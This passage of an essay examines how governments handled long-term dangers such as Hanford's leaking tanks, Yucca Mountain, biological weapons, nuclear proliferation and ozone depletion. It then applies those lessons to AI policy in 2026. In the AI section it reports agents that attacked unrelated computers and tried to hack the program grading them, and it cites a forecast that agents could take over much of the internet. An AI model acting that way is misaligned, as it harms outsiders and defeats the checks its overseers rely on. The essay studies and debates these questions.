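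Hanford has 177 tanks holding about 56 million gallons of waste. The US Energy Department, which later took over the site, lists 67 of them as known or suspected leakers and estimates that they have lost about a million gallons. Unlike the danger in the arithmetic example, this one grew each year as the steel corroded. Repairs also became more expensive, so a president who refused to pay for them left a worse problem to the next president.

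In 1989 the federal government and Washington state agreed on a clean-up of Hanford that was supposed to take about thirty years. Construction of a plant to turn the radioactive waste into glass began in 2002, and the plant made its first glass in October 2025, using some of the less radioactive waste. The part that will treat the most dangerous waste is unfinished. In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that the rest of the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. It has recently spent about $3 billion a year at Hanford. At that rate, the work would take about 120 years even at the lower estimate.

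Some of the delay had technical causes. The tanks contain different mixtures of chemicals, and nobody had built a plant like this at such a scale. Waiting can also reveal cheaper methods. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has reported that setting some of the less radioactive waste in a kind of cement could save tens of billions of dollars. The state long insisted on glass, but in January 2025 it accepted cement for some waste from 22 tanks, provided the Energy Department buries it elsewhere. These reasons help explain the slow progress since 1989, but not why the AEC kept filling temporary tanks for decades.

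### Yucca Mountain

The most radioactive glass from Hanford and the used fuel from commercial reactors will both need a permanent disposal site. A 1982 law required the Energy Department to find sites for deep underground repositories, and most people expected one in the west and another in the east. Power companies paid a fee for disposal, and the government promised to start collecting their fuel by 31 January 1998.

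The plan to share the burden did not last. In May 1986, a few months before congressional elections, the Energy Department suspended its search for a second repository in the eastern states, where the possible sites had provoked protests. It said lower forecasts of waste had made a second repository less urgent. For the first repository, it had shortlisted Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Hanford in Washington State, and a site in Texas. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in a law that Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada bill". The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had only four members of Congress.

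There was also a technical case for the choice. In 1986 the department had compared five sites and ranked Yucca Mountain first and Hanford last, and studying one site was much cheaper than studying three. But Congress chose the site before the detailed studies that were supposed to inform the decision, so Nevadans had good reason to distrust the results of those studies.

Congress approved Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site of a nuclear waste repository in 2002, over the objections of the state's governor, and the Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008. By then Nevada was closely contested in presidential elections, and one of its senators, Harry Reid, led the Senate majority. Barack Obama campaigned against the repository that year, and in 2010 his administration tried to withdraw the application. The Government Accountability Office found that the administration had not cited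 technical or safety reasons. In reports completed in 2015, the nuclear regulator's staff concluded that the design met most of the requirements, but that the government did not control the necessary land and water. President Trump asked Congress for money to revive the project, then dropped it in February 2020, another election year.

The government had spent about $15 billion on Yucca Mountain, yet more than 90,000 tons of used fuel still sit at reactor sites around the country, most of them in states that expected to be rid of it by now. Steel and concrete casks can hold solid fuel safely for decades, so this is not an emergency like the tanks at Hanford, and waiting is easier to defend. But courts have made the government compensate the power companies for breaking its promise to collect the fuel. By September 2024 it had paid about $11 billion, and it expects to owe tens of billions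 more. The money comes from a permanent fund for legal judgments, so no energy secretary has to find it in the department's budget and Congress does not have to vote on it each year.

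## How some errors were corrected and some dangers contained

Governments dealt with some dangers instead of leaving them to their successors. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. Nuclear weapons spread to far fewer countries than many experts had forecast. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Successes are as easy to misread as failures, because a policy can get credit for something that would have happened anyway.

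### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States had stocks of germs for use against people and crops, but no settled policy on when to use them. On 30 April Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review because he expected public criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes his memo. The Pentagon submitted its contribution to the review late, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

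In October the National Security Council's staff set out four choices, from keeping a full arsenal to doing only defensive research, and noted which agencies supported each. Their paper, *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, which the State Department has reproduced, concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Disease takes time to appear, so the United States might not know that it had been attacked, or by whom. Retaliation with germs would start late and then take more time to work. Nobody could reliably predict how far the germs would spread, and in an all-out war nuclear weapons would make them redundant. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured defensive research only.

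Senior officials sent the study back for more work, partly to get a clearer line between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019). The president's scientific advisers had already concluded that the United States should end the offensive programme and destroy the stocks, and Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on their recommendation. Matthew Meselson, who knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard, sent him papers making a similar case. Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

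The same officials reviewed chemical weapons in the same months, but Nixon kept those weapons for deterrence and retaliation, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records. Nerve gas had a plausible use, because an American reply to a Soviet gas attack in Europe would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and heavy clothing too. Nixon also kept tear gas, which American troops were using in Vietnam. A careful review could therefore end a weapon that hardly anyone wanted, but not one the generals had a use for.

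In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. Soviet leaders greatly expanded their own programme in the early 1970s. But the case for renunciation did not depend on Soviet restraint, because germs were a poor response to a germ attack.

### The nuclear powers that never appeared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the warning to a secret memo from Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, for a total of twelve, although he added that many others could follow as costs fell. In June the intelligence agencies finished their own estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences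 of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They also named eight countries with the means to build a bomb, but thought that only China had started.

| Country | Among McNamara's eight? | Intelligence estimate, June 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Programme under way | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Yes | Would probably try | Built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | Yes | Unlikely under Nehru | Tested in 1974 |
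| South Africa | Yes | Not listed | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| Sweden | Yes | Uncertain | Never built one |
| Japan | Yes | Unlikely | Never built one |
| West Germany | Yes | No sign of plans | Never built one |
| Australia | Yes | Not listed | Never built one |
| Canada | No | Able, but unlikely | Never built one |
| Italy | No | Highly unlikely | Never built one |

The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) quotes the agencies' prediction that there would be no "widespread proliferation" in the next ten years. The agencies were right, and much calmer than President Kennedy was in public. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes Kennedy, who was arguing for a test ban, as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful". The accuracy of such a conditional warning is hard to judge, because heeding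 it may prevent the outcome it predicts.

Forecasters also sometimes underestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In 1964 the agencies thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*. But *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed sixty years of forecasts and found that they generally overstated the spread, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. The second finding is some evidence against the idea that outsiders correct official alarm.

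Yusuf partly blames the early pessimism on an assumption that countries able to build a bomb would do so, which he thinks China's test exposed. But the agencies had rejected this assumption in June 1963, when they wrote that political aims would matter more than wealth or skill. They estimated that a first test would cost $140 million to $180 million, which many countries could afford. Canada could have tested a bomb within two years of deciding to, but had chosen not to build one.

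In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk, reviews the main explanations for why so many countries made that choice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. After India's test in 1974, suppliers tightened export controls. The superpowers protected allies who stayed non-nuclear and threatened sanctions or worse against countries that did not. Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered most.

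Each explanation fits some countries better than others. The treaty cannot explain why Canada abstained before it existed. American protection fits West Germany and Japan, but not Sweden, which was neutral, or Britain and France, which built bombs despite being allies. American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, but Pakistan and North Korea accepted the penalties. In a 1985 memo that Lavoy summarises, intelligence analysts concluded that the incentives to build a bomb had never been as strong as people once thought, and that policy had since strengthened the disincentives. That seems the best general account. The explanations also overlap. For example, Japan has little use for a bomb partly because the United States has promised to defend it.

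Two years after Kennedy's warning, a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, the official who had publicly corrected the missile gap claim, told President Johnson that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* also predicted that other countries would probably not abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for two more decades, but most countries still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

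*Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that a shared picture of nuclear history has kept American experts from imagining new policies. But past nuclear restraint does not guarantee future restraint. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances that Russia later broke. A task force at Harvard's Belfer Center warns that the risk of more countries seeking the bomb is rising, partly because allies are less sure of American protection.

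### Mueller's case against alarm

In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), the political scientist John Mueller argues, more radically, that nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because leaders found them expensive, dangerous, likely to provoke neighbours and nearly useless in war. He also doubts that they prevented a third world war, since neither superpower wanted one. In his view, the fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than the weapons have, because efforts to keep them from hostile governments, above all in Iraq, have killed more people than the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

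His comparison of deaths is rough but not absurd. It includes deaths from the sanctions of the 1990s, and later research found that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey behind the highest estimates of those deaths. Still, the war that began in 2003 killed well over 100,000 people, and the two atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000.

Mueller is less convincing about the risk of a large war. People in 1939 remembered the First World War, and that did not prevent the Second. Mueller answers that there would not have been another war in Europe without Hitler. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out a similar leader in the future.

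Luck also played a part. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some crew members' accounts, the captain wanted to use the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If there were ten such scares, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 60 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent. Mueller could reply that the true risk was much smaller, because other people and procedures stood between each mistake and a war. Nobody can settle this from a record that contains no nuclear wars between great powers.

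Mueller's argument is therefore strong on the spread of nuclear weapons but weak on the worst case. He also underrates what alarm can achieve. Alarm helped produce the missile build-up of the 1960s and the invasion of Iraq, but it also helped produce the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, in two steps:

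Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction with ozone leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs stay in the air for a century. The benefits of acting would therefore come slowly, as prevented cases of skin cancer.

DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, disputed the theory but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s, then cut back the work around 1980, when new rules seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Without regulation, few customers would buy them because they would cost more than CFCs. American manufacturers also feared that Congress would restrict them but not their European competitors, which made an international limit attractive.

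Industry's interest in substitutes made agreement much easier, but the threat of regulation had helped create that interest. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and environmental groups were suing the government to go further.

The issue became more urgent in 1985, when scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software had marked the readings as possible errors and scientists were still checking them. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the loss, so negotiators officially left it out of their discussions. They still signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

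The United States had unusually good reasons to sign the Montreal Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an official estimate that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring health benefits worth more than $3 trillion. The benefits to Americans would have been far larger than the costs even if no other country had joined. Some officials still objected, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. President Reagan, who had recently had skin cancer removed from his nose, overruled them.

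DuPont's conduct after the signing shows that evidence could change a company's position once a profitable alternative was in sight. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that science did not justify a dramatic reduction in CFCs. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

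Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times as the science improved and have now ended about 99 per cent of production of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the reductions after 1985

On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The film probably strengthened his long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, but it can't explain a treaty signed four years later. In the same diary entry he resolved to keep a strong deterrent, and new American missiles arrived in Europe on schedule that November. Some accounts treat the film as a turning point, and Reagan did give a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But within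 weeks of seeing the film, he had also received a briefing on the American war plan and learned that some Soviet leaders truly feared an attack.

The larger change was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to revive an economy in which the armed forces consumed perhaps 15 per cent of output or more. Khrushchev had wanted similar savings in 1959 but bluffed to hide Soviet weakness, whereas Gorbachev let American inspectors in. The treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and allowed inspectors to watch the destruction and to live outside a missile factory in each country. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

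Economic trouble did not make this inevitable, since Soviet leaders had kept building weapons through a decade of slowing growth. Gorbachev also had to overcome resistance in the army. In May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the army's embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The cuts have lasted longer than the agreements. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

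### Which correctives worked

Six things helped in these cases and in earlier ones: independent measurement, advisers with no stake in the outcome, written dissent, separate regulators, disclosure, and a leader with the right interests. Successful cases can show how each one helped, but not how often it helps, so the failures matter as much.

Independent measurement has the best record. Satellite photographs ended the belief that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles, and the British station in Antarctica established an ozone loss that NASA was still checking. In 1986 a private American group placed seismometers near the main Soviet test site with Moscow's permission, which weakened the claim that the Soviets would never allow monitoring on their soil. In 2018 scientists noticed that a banned CFC was declining in the air more slowly than expected and traced much of the new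 pollution to eastern China, where production then fell. But measurement can only establish what exists, which doesn't determine how a government responds or always reveal what a facility is for. The United States built 1,000 ICBMs after satellite photographs had shown that it was ahead, and such photographs cannot distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

Advisers without a financial or career stake helped Nixon review biological weapons policy in 1969, as others had helped Eisenhower study a test ban in 1958. Such advisers are rarely neutral in every sense. Meselson, for example, had been campaigning against biological weapons for years. Their greater weakness is that leaders can stop listening to them. Nixon abolished his scientific advisory committee in 1973, after some members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

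Written dissent is often more useful to historians than to decision-makers. In 1960 naval intelligence correctly objected that its colleagues were giving too little weight to the withdrawal of Soviet help from China's bomb programme. The 1969 paper on biological weapons made better use of disagreement by naming the specific option each agency supported, which made it clear that the Joint Chiefs were alone in their position. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its doubts that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but few members of Congress read the full estimate before voting on the war.

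There is less evidence for separating promoters from regulators, but it is encouraging. After Congress broke up the AEC, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission disowned a reassuring summary it had inherited. The government's weapons plants had no outside regulator, and Hanford's tanks went on leaking, though they were already old. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2024 its independent successor refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. But a separate regulator can still overlook dangers. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the American commission had largely neglected its own study's warnings about small leaks.

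Delayed disclosure can still change policy, though it comes too late for many of the victims. The Senate investigation of 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept germs it was forbidden to have, and the radiation inquiry of 1995 established what officials had hidden from patients. Disclosure can take decades. The CIA released a fuller text of its 1963 estimate on nuclear proliferation only in 2026, and it still withheld passages about Israel.

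A leader whose own interests favour the long-term solution can achieve more than any of these, but institutions can't produce one when needed. Such a leader also doesn't take the long view on everything. Gorbachev opened missile sites to inspectors while denying that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals could easily do without, in the same year that he refused to halt MIRV testing.

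## What the record suggests for artificial intelligence and other high-risk technologies

Historians of dangerous technologies mostly study decisions that went wrong, so the best-known cases are a poor sample. Suppose that an agency had money at stake in eight of ten famous failures. That would be weak evidence that money caused them, because an agency may well have had money at stake in eight of ten successes too. Successes are also harder to find, since few people write histories of warnings that officials quietly heeded. Hindsight also makes even honest errors look careless.

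Under American law, many secret papers eventually become public, so the faults of American officials are unusually well documented. Russia still keeps the records of the 1971 decision to expand the Soviet biological weapons programme secret, and China has released very little about its nuclear decisions. A reader could wrongly conclude that Americans reason worse than everyone else. The papers also often take decades to come out, so anyone looking for motivated reasoning in the disputes of 2026 has to work mainly from public statements, which are poor evidence of what people privately believe.

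### What scholars take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about artificial intelligence (AI). Few propose simply copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe how rival AI powers might behave. Others use failures like the Baruch Plan as warnings, or argue that bold proposals for AI are not absurd because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb.

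The works disagree about secrecy. One finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success in keeping early fission research secret. Another argues that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping their key ideas secret until that work is done, because Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos. According to a third, secrecy is harmful in itself because it damages an organisation's deliberations and other countries' trust.

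Writers also disagree about whether inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty. Many doubt it because software is hard to see and changes quickly. One author thinks inspection could become manageable if it focused on the advanced chips that AI needs, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. The works on domestic safety rules are the most optimistic. They recommend, for example, requiring developers to show that a risk is below an agreed limit before they go ahead. The history of reactor risk figures suggests that a developer who needs a low estimate can often produce one, so such a rule would depend heavily on who checks the calculation.

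Hatz's review included only works that draw recommendations from a nuclear case, which probably favours authors who find the comparison useful. Hatz does discuss critics, and accepts that historical events cannot be rerun and that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from. Hatz also notes that AI changes so fast that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish writing about it.

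### Checking that a race is real

During both the German bomb scare and the missile gap, the United States rushed to beat a country that had decided not to rush. These cases suggest that anyone who feels pressed to hurry should first check whether the rival is hurrying too.

Let q be the chance that the rival is racing, L the loss if the rival wins because we stood still, and C the loss from a needless sprint. If sprinting is sure to prevent L, it is worthwhile when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C. If L is nine times as large as C, any chance of a race above 10 per cent is enough. The scientists who feared a Nazi bomb were therefore right to start work without proof. But q changes as evidence comes in, and a project that has started is hard to stop. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter and left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues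 stayed.

AI may differ because many people who work on it think a hurried project could go disastrously wrong whether or not anyone else is racing. In that case the cost C applies either way, and sprinting is worthwhile only when q × L is greater than C. If L is twice C, the chance of a race needed to justify sprinting rises from 33 to 50 per cent. If a botched sprint would be worse than losing, no evidence about the rival could justify one. Much of the argument about racing China is about the relative size of these two losses, which intelligence about China cannot settle.

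Checking can also reveal that a rival is ahead of schedule, as the Soviet Union was with its first atomic bomb.

### Whether leaders will cope

One pessimistic argument is that political leaders will probably fail to govern AI well because they failed with nuclear weapons, which were an easier test. The physics was settled, experts agreed that the bomb worked, and everyone had seen what it did to Hiroshima, yet governments still built tens of thousands of bombs. AI is harder to understand, its dangers are harder to predict, and it is much more useful in ordinary life.

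Optimists point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which many people at the time would not have expected. They add that leaders have a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too, and that, given time, warnings spread from scientists to policy advisers to politicians.

Both arguments depend on what counts as passing. Leaders failed to prevent an arms race but avoided a nuclear war, partly thanks to luck and to junior officers such as Petrov. They later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and destroyed most of the stockpile. Another objection to the optimists is that people can look back only on disasters that left survivors. This matters greatly for human extinction but less for nuclear war, which would probably have left many.

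The pessimists are right that AI is the harder case in most respects, but some of them wrongly expected that dangerous AI would give no clear warning until it was too late. It gave one in the summer of 2026, when a group of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers unrelated to the task that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given them. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but the incident helped to start a serious political argument about slowing down AI development.

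### How AI differs

Private companies develop the most advanced AI, whereas governments developed the bomb. Companies have to please investors as well as officials, and they face competitors. They also have no duty to open their files to the public, so historians may never get the kind of record that exposed the AEC. Disclosure will depend on lawsuits, employees and whatever access outside investigators negotiate.

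AI also changes much faster, so short-termism may not explain why politicians ignore its dangers. Hanford's tanks leaked decades after the officials who filled them had left. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving group of agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. If he is right, the politicians who ignore the danger will still be in office when it arrives, so they cannot be counting on leaving it to a successor. They would have to disbelieve the forecast or want something else more than they want to prevent the danger.

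Software is easy to copy, so a company that releases a model for anyone to download can never take it back, whereas a country can give up its enriched uranium. Software is also hard to inspect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by the policy scholar Aditya Sinha, points out that a data centre training a more powerful model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. Seismologists eventually learned to detect underground nuclear tests from a distance, but nobody has yet built an instrument that can measure remotely how fast an AI system is improving.

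Finally, AI has large civilian benefits. Amodei expects it to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, people would die because of a needless delay. The United States lost almost nothing by giving up germ weapons, so Nixon's decision is a poor guide to how governments will treat a technology that people want.

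### The race with China

American officials often describe AI as a race with a single winner. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, opposed a plan to test models before release, saying, "China's gonna win if we do this".

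The competition with China in AI is real, unlike the missile gap. Chinese companies release AI models that anyone can test, so their progress is much easier to see than Soviet missiles were. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. There is less public evidence about whether China is making an all-out effort to build AI that improves itself, and about whether it would carry on if the United States slowed down. The missile estimates of the 1950s demonstrated that a close competitor's ability to make such an effort does not show that it will.

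The idea that the race has a single prize is also an assumption. The New Indian Express article describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In the model, the more each side believes that the winner takes everything, the less room there is for agreement. When the leader wants to pause and the country behind wants to use the pause to catch up, the way out is for the second country to become more afraid of a catastrophe, which cutting off its chips does not achieve.

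The race argument is suspiciously easy to adapt to different policies. Sacks has used it to oppose government testing, and Amodei uses it to support limits on selling chips to China. Yet in September Sacks told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "go ahead" and slow down. If waiting for safety tests would let China win, a slowdown by the two leading companies should too. Sacks may simply have doubted that they would slow down.

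Amodei may also be avoiding a trade-off. He argues in his essay that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Soviet leaders made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. China has an interest in objecting because it wants the chips, but the objection has some basis, since the plan would slow everyone down while the leader kept its lead.

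### The secret testing framework

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By the beginning of August, officials had finished the rules for these reviews, which they call a voluntary framework, but they have not published them. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or even say whether a company took part.

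Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official list of what it withheld and why:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice |
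| Draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice only |
| Messages naming "trusted partners" who may use a model early | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and business confidentiality |

As with fallout secrets, it is useful to ask who could exploit the information. Details of the tests could help a company pass them without making its model safer, or show an attacker what the government fears most. Hackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to choose targets. These are respectable reasons for secrecy. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from learning which law allows the reviews, and the government did not cite national security when it withheld that record. Governments have a legitimate interest in getting frank legal advice, but this one could have stated its legal authority without releasing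 the draft.

A White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy by saying that officials would not "broadcast" information merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In the 1950s, the AEC similarly asked researchers to keep unclassified findings from the press. The resemblance does not prove a similar motive, because the AEC's reasons were revealed by memos that came out decades later, and no comparable documents are available in 2026. Protect Democracy suspects that the administration could use the reviews to reward friendly companies and punish others, but it has not shown that this has happened.

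The government has also become less open about its findings. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as a move by the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain control of the testing. The White House says its agencies are working together. Security concerns and a struggle between agencies could both have motivated the order, as they often did in decisions about missiles. The order deprived outsiders of one of the few independent measurements they had.

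### The calls to slow down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business soon supported it. He worried mainly that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then reaching an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually one that included China. In a second essay on 30 November, he asked Congress for mandatory audits, government power to block dangerous models, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help build the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Altman called for limits the same day, and that Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

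Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that audits are a fixed cost. A $20 million certificate would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with revenue of $20 billion but would bankrupt a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Exempting small companies would mostly solve this. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was already arguing in 2025 for thresholds that protect start-ups. But an exemption would leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

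Anthropic has interests at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. It raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the second essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Sacks has opposing interests, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups that heavy regulation would hurt. These interests don't show that either man is wrong.

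The four signs of motivated reasoning are mixed. Little evidence suggests that Amodei privately disbelieves what he says in public. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, has said publicly that colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and VandeHei and Allen mention reporting that many employees of both companies think their strongest models are no longer safe to release. This is evidence against deception, but not against motivated reasoning.

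Whether Amodei's conclusions seem to favor his interests depends on which conclusions a critic examines. Sacks thinks he exaggerates the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues nearly the opposite, that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology. This second suspicion is at least as plausible as the first, because a person who runs an AI company has a strong reason to think that AI is dangerous enough to need careful builders but not so dangerous that nobody should build it.

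One way to check for motivated reasoning is to compare what people said when their interests were different. Amodei asked the Senate to regulate AI in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and well behind OpenAI, so he supported regulation before he had a lead to protect. But he also writes that slowing down made "little sense" in 2023, and he began to recommend it only after Anthropic had reached the front. He explains that the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is reasonable, but someone protecting a lead would say the same. Elon Musk's position is harder to explain. According to The New Indian Express, he and the heads of Meta and Nvidia persuaded Trump in August to drop a plan for a self-regulating body because it would entrench the three top AI companies. A month later he wrote, "Dario is right". The incident at Hugging Face may have changed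 his mind, but his endorsement did not commit him to anything.

Actions that cost money are better evidence than essays. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety work. Google had released four new models since mid-October, so the delay could lose Anthropic customers. But Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and it waits only 14 days before letting its new models help with research, far less than it wants the law to require of everyone. A company that waits alone mainly helps its competitors, so asking the law to require a longer wait than it adopts voluntarily is consistent with good faith, but also with wanting competitors to slow down.

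Sacks replied in September that the companies should "stop pretending" they need permission, since fear of lawsuits and customer demands already give them reason to be careful. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Townhall, 2026) reproduces his post. He is right that two leading companies could slow down immediately. His argument about customers is weaker, because the agents attacked outsiders, and a company's customers may not mind harm to other people. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

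Sacks also doubts that METR, which evaluates AI models, is independent of Anthropic, because he thinks it is too close to the company's investors and staff. This worry is fair, whatever his reasons. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators and can have parts of their reports removed. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor the company chooses and pays is better than none, but has less freedom than the separate regulators who replaced the AEC.

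### Separating motive from merit

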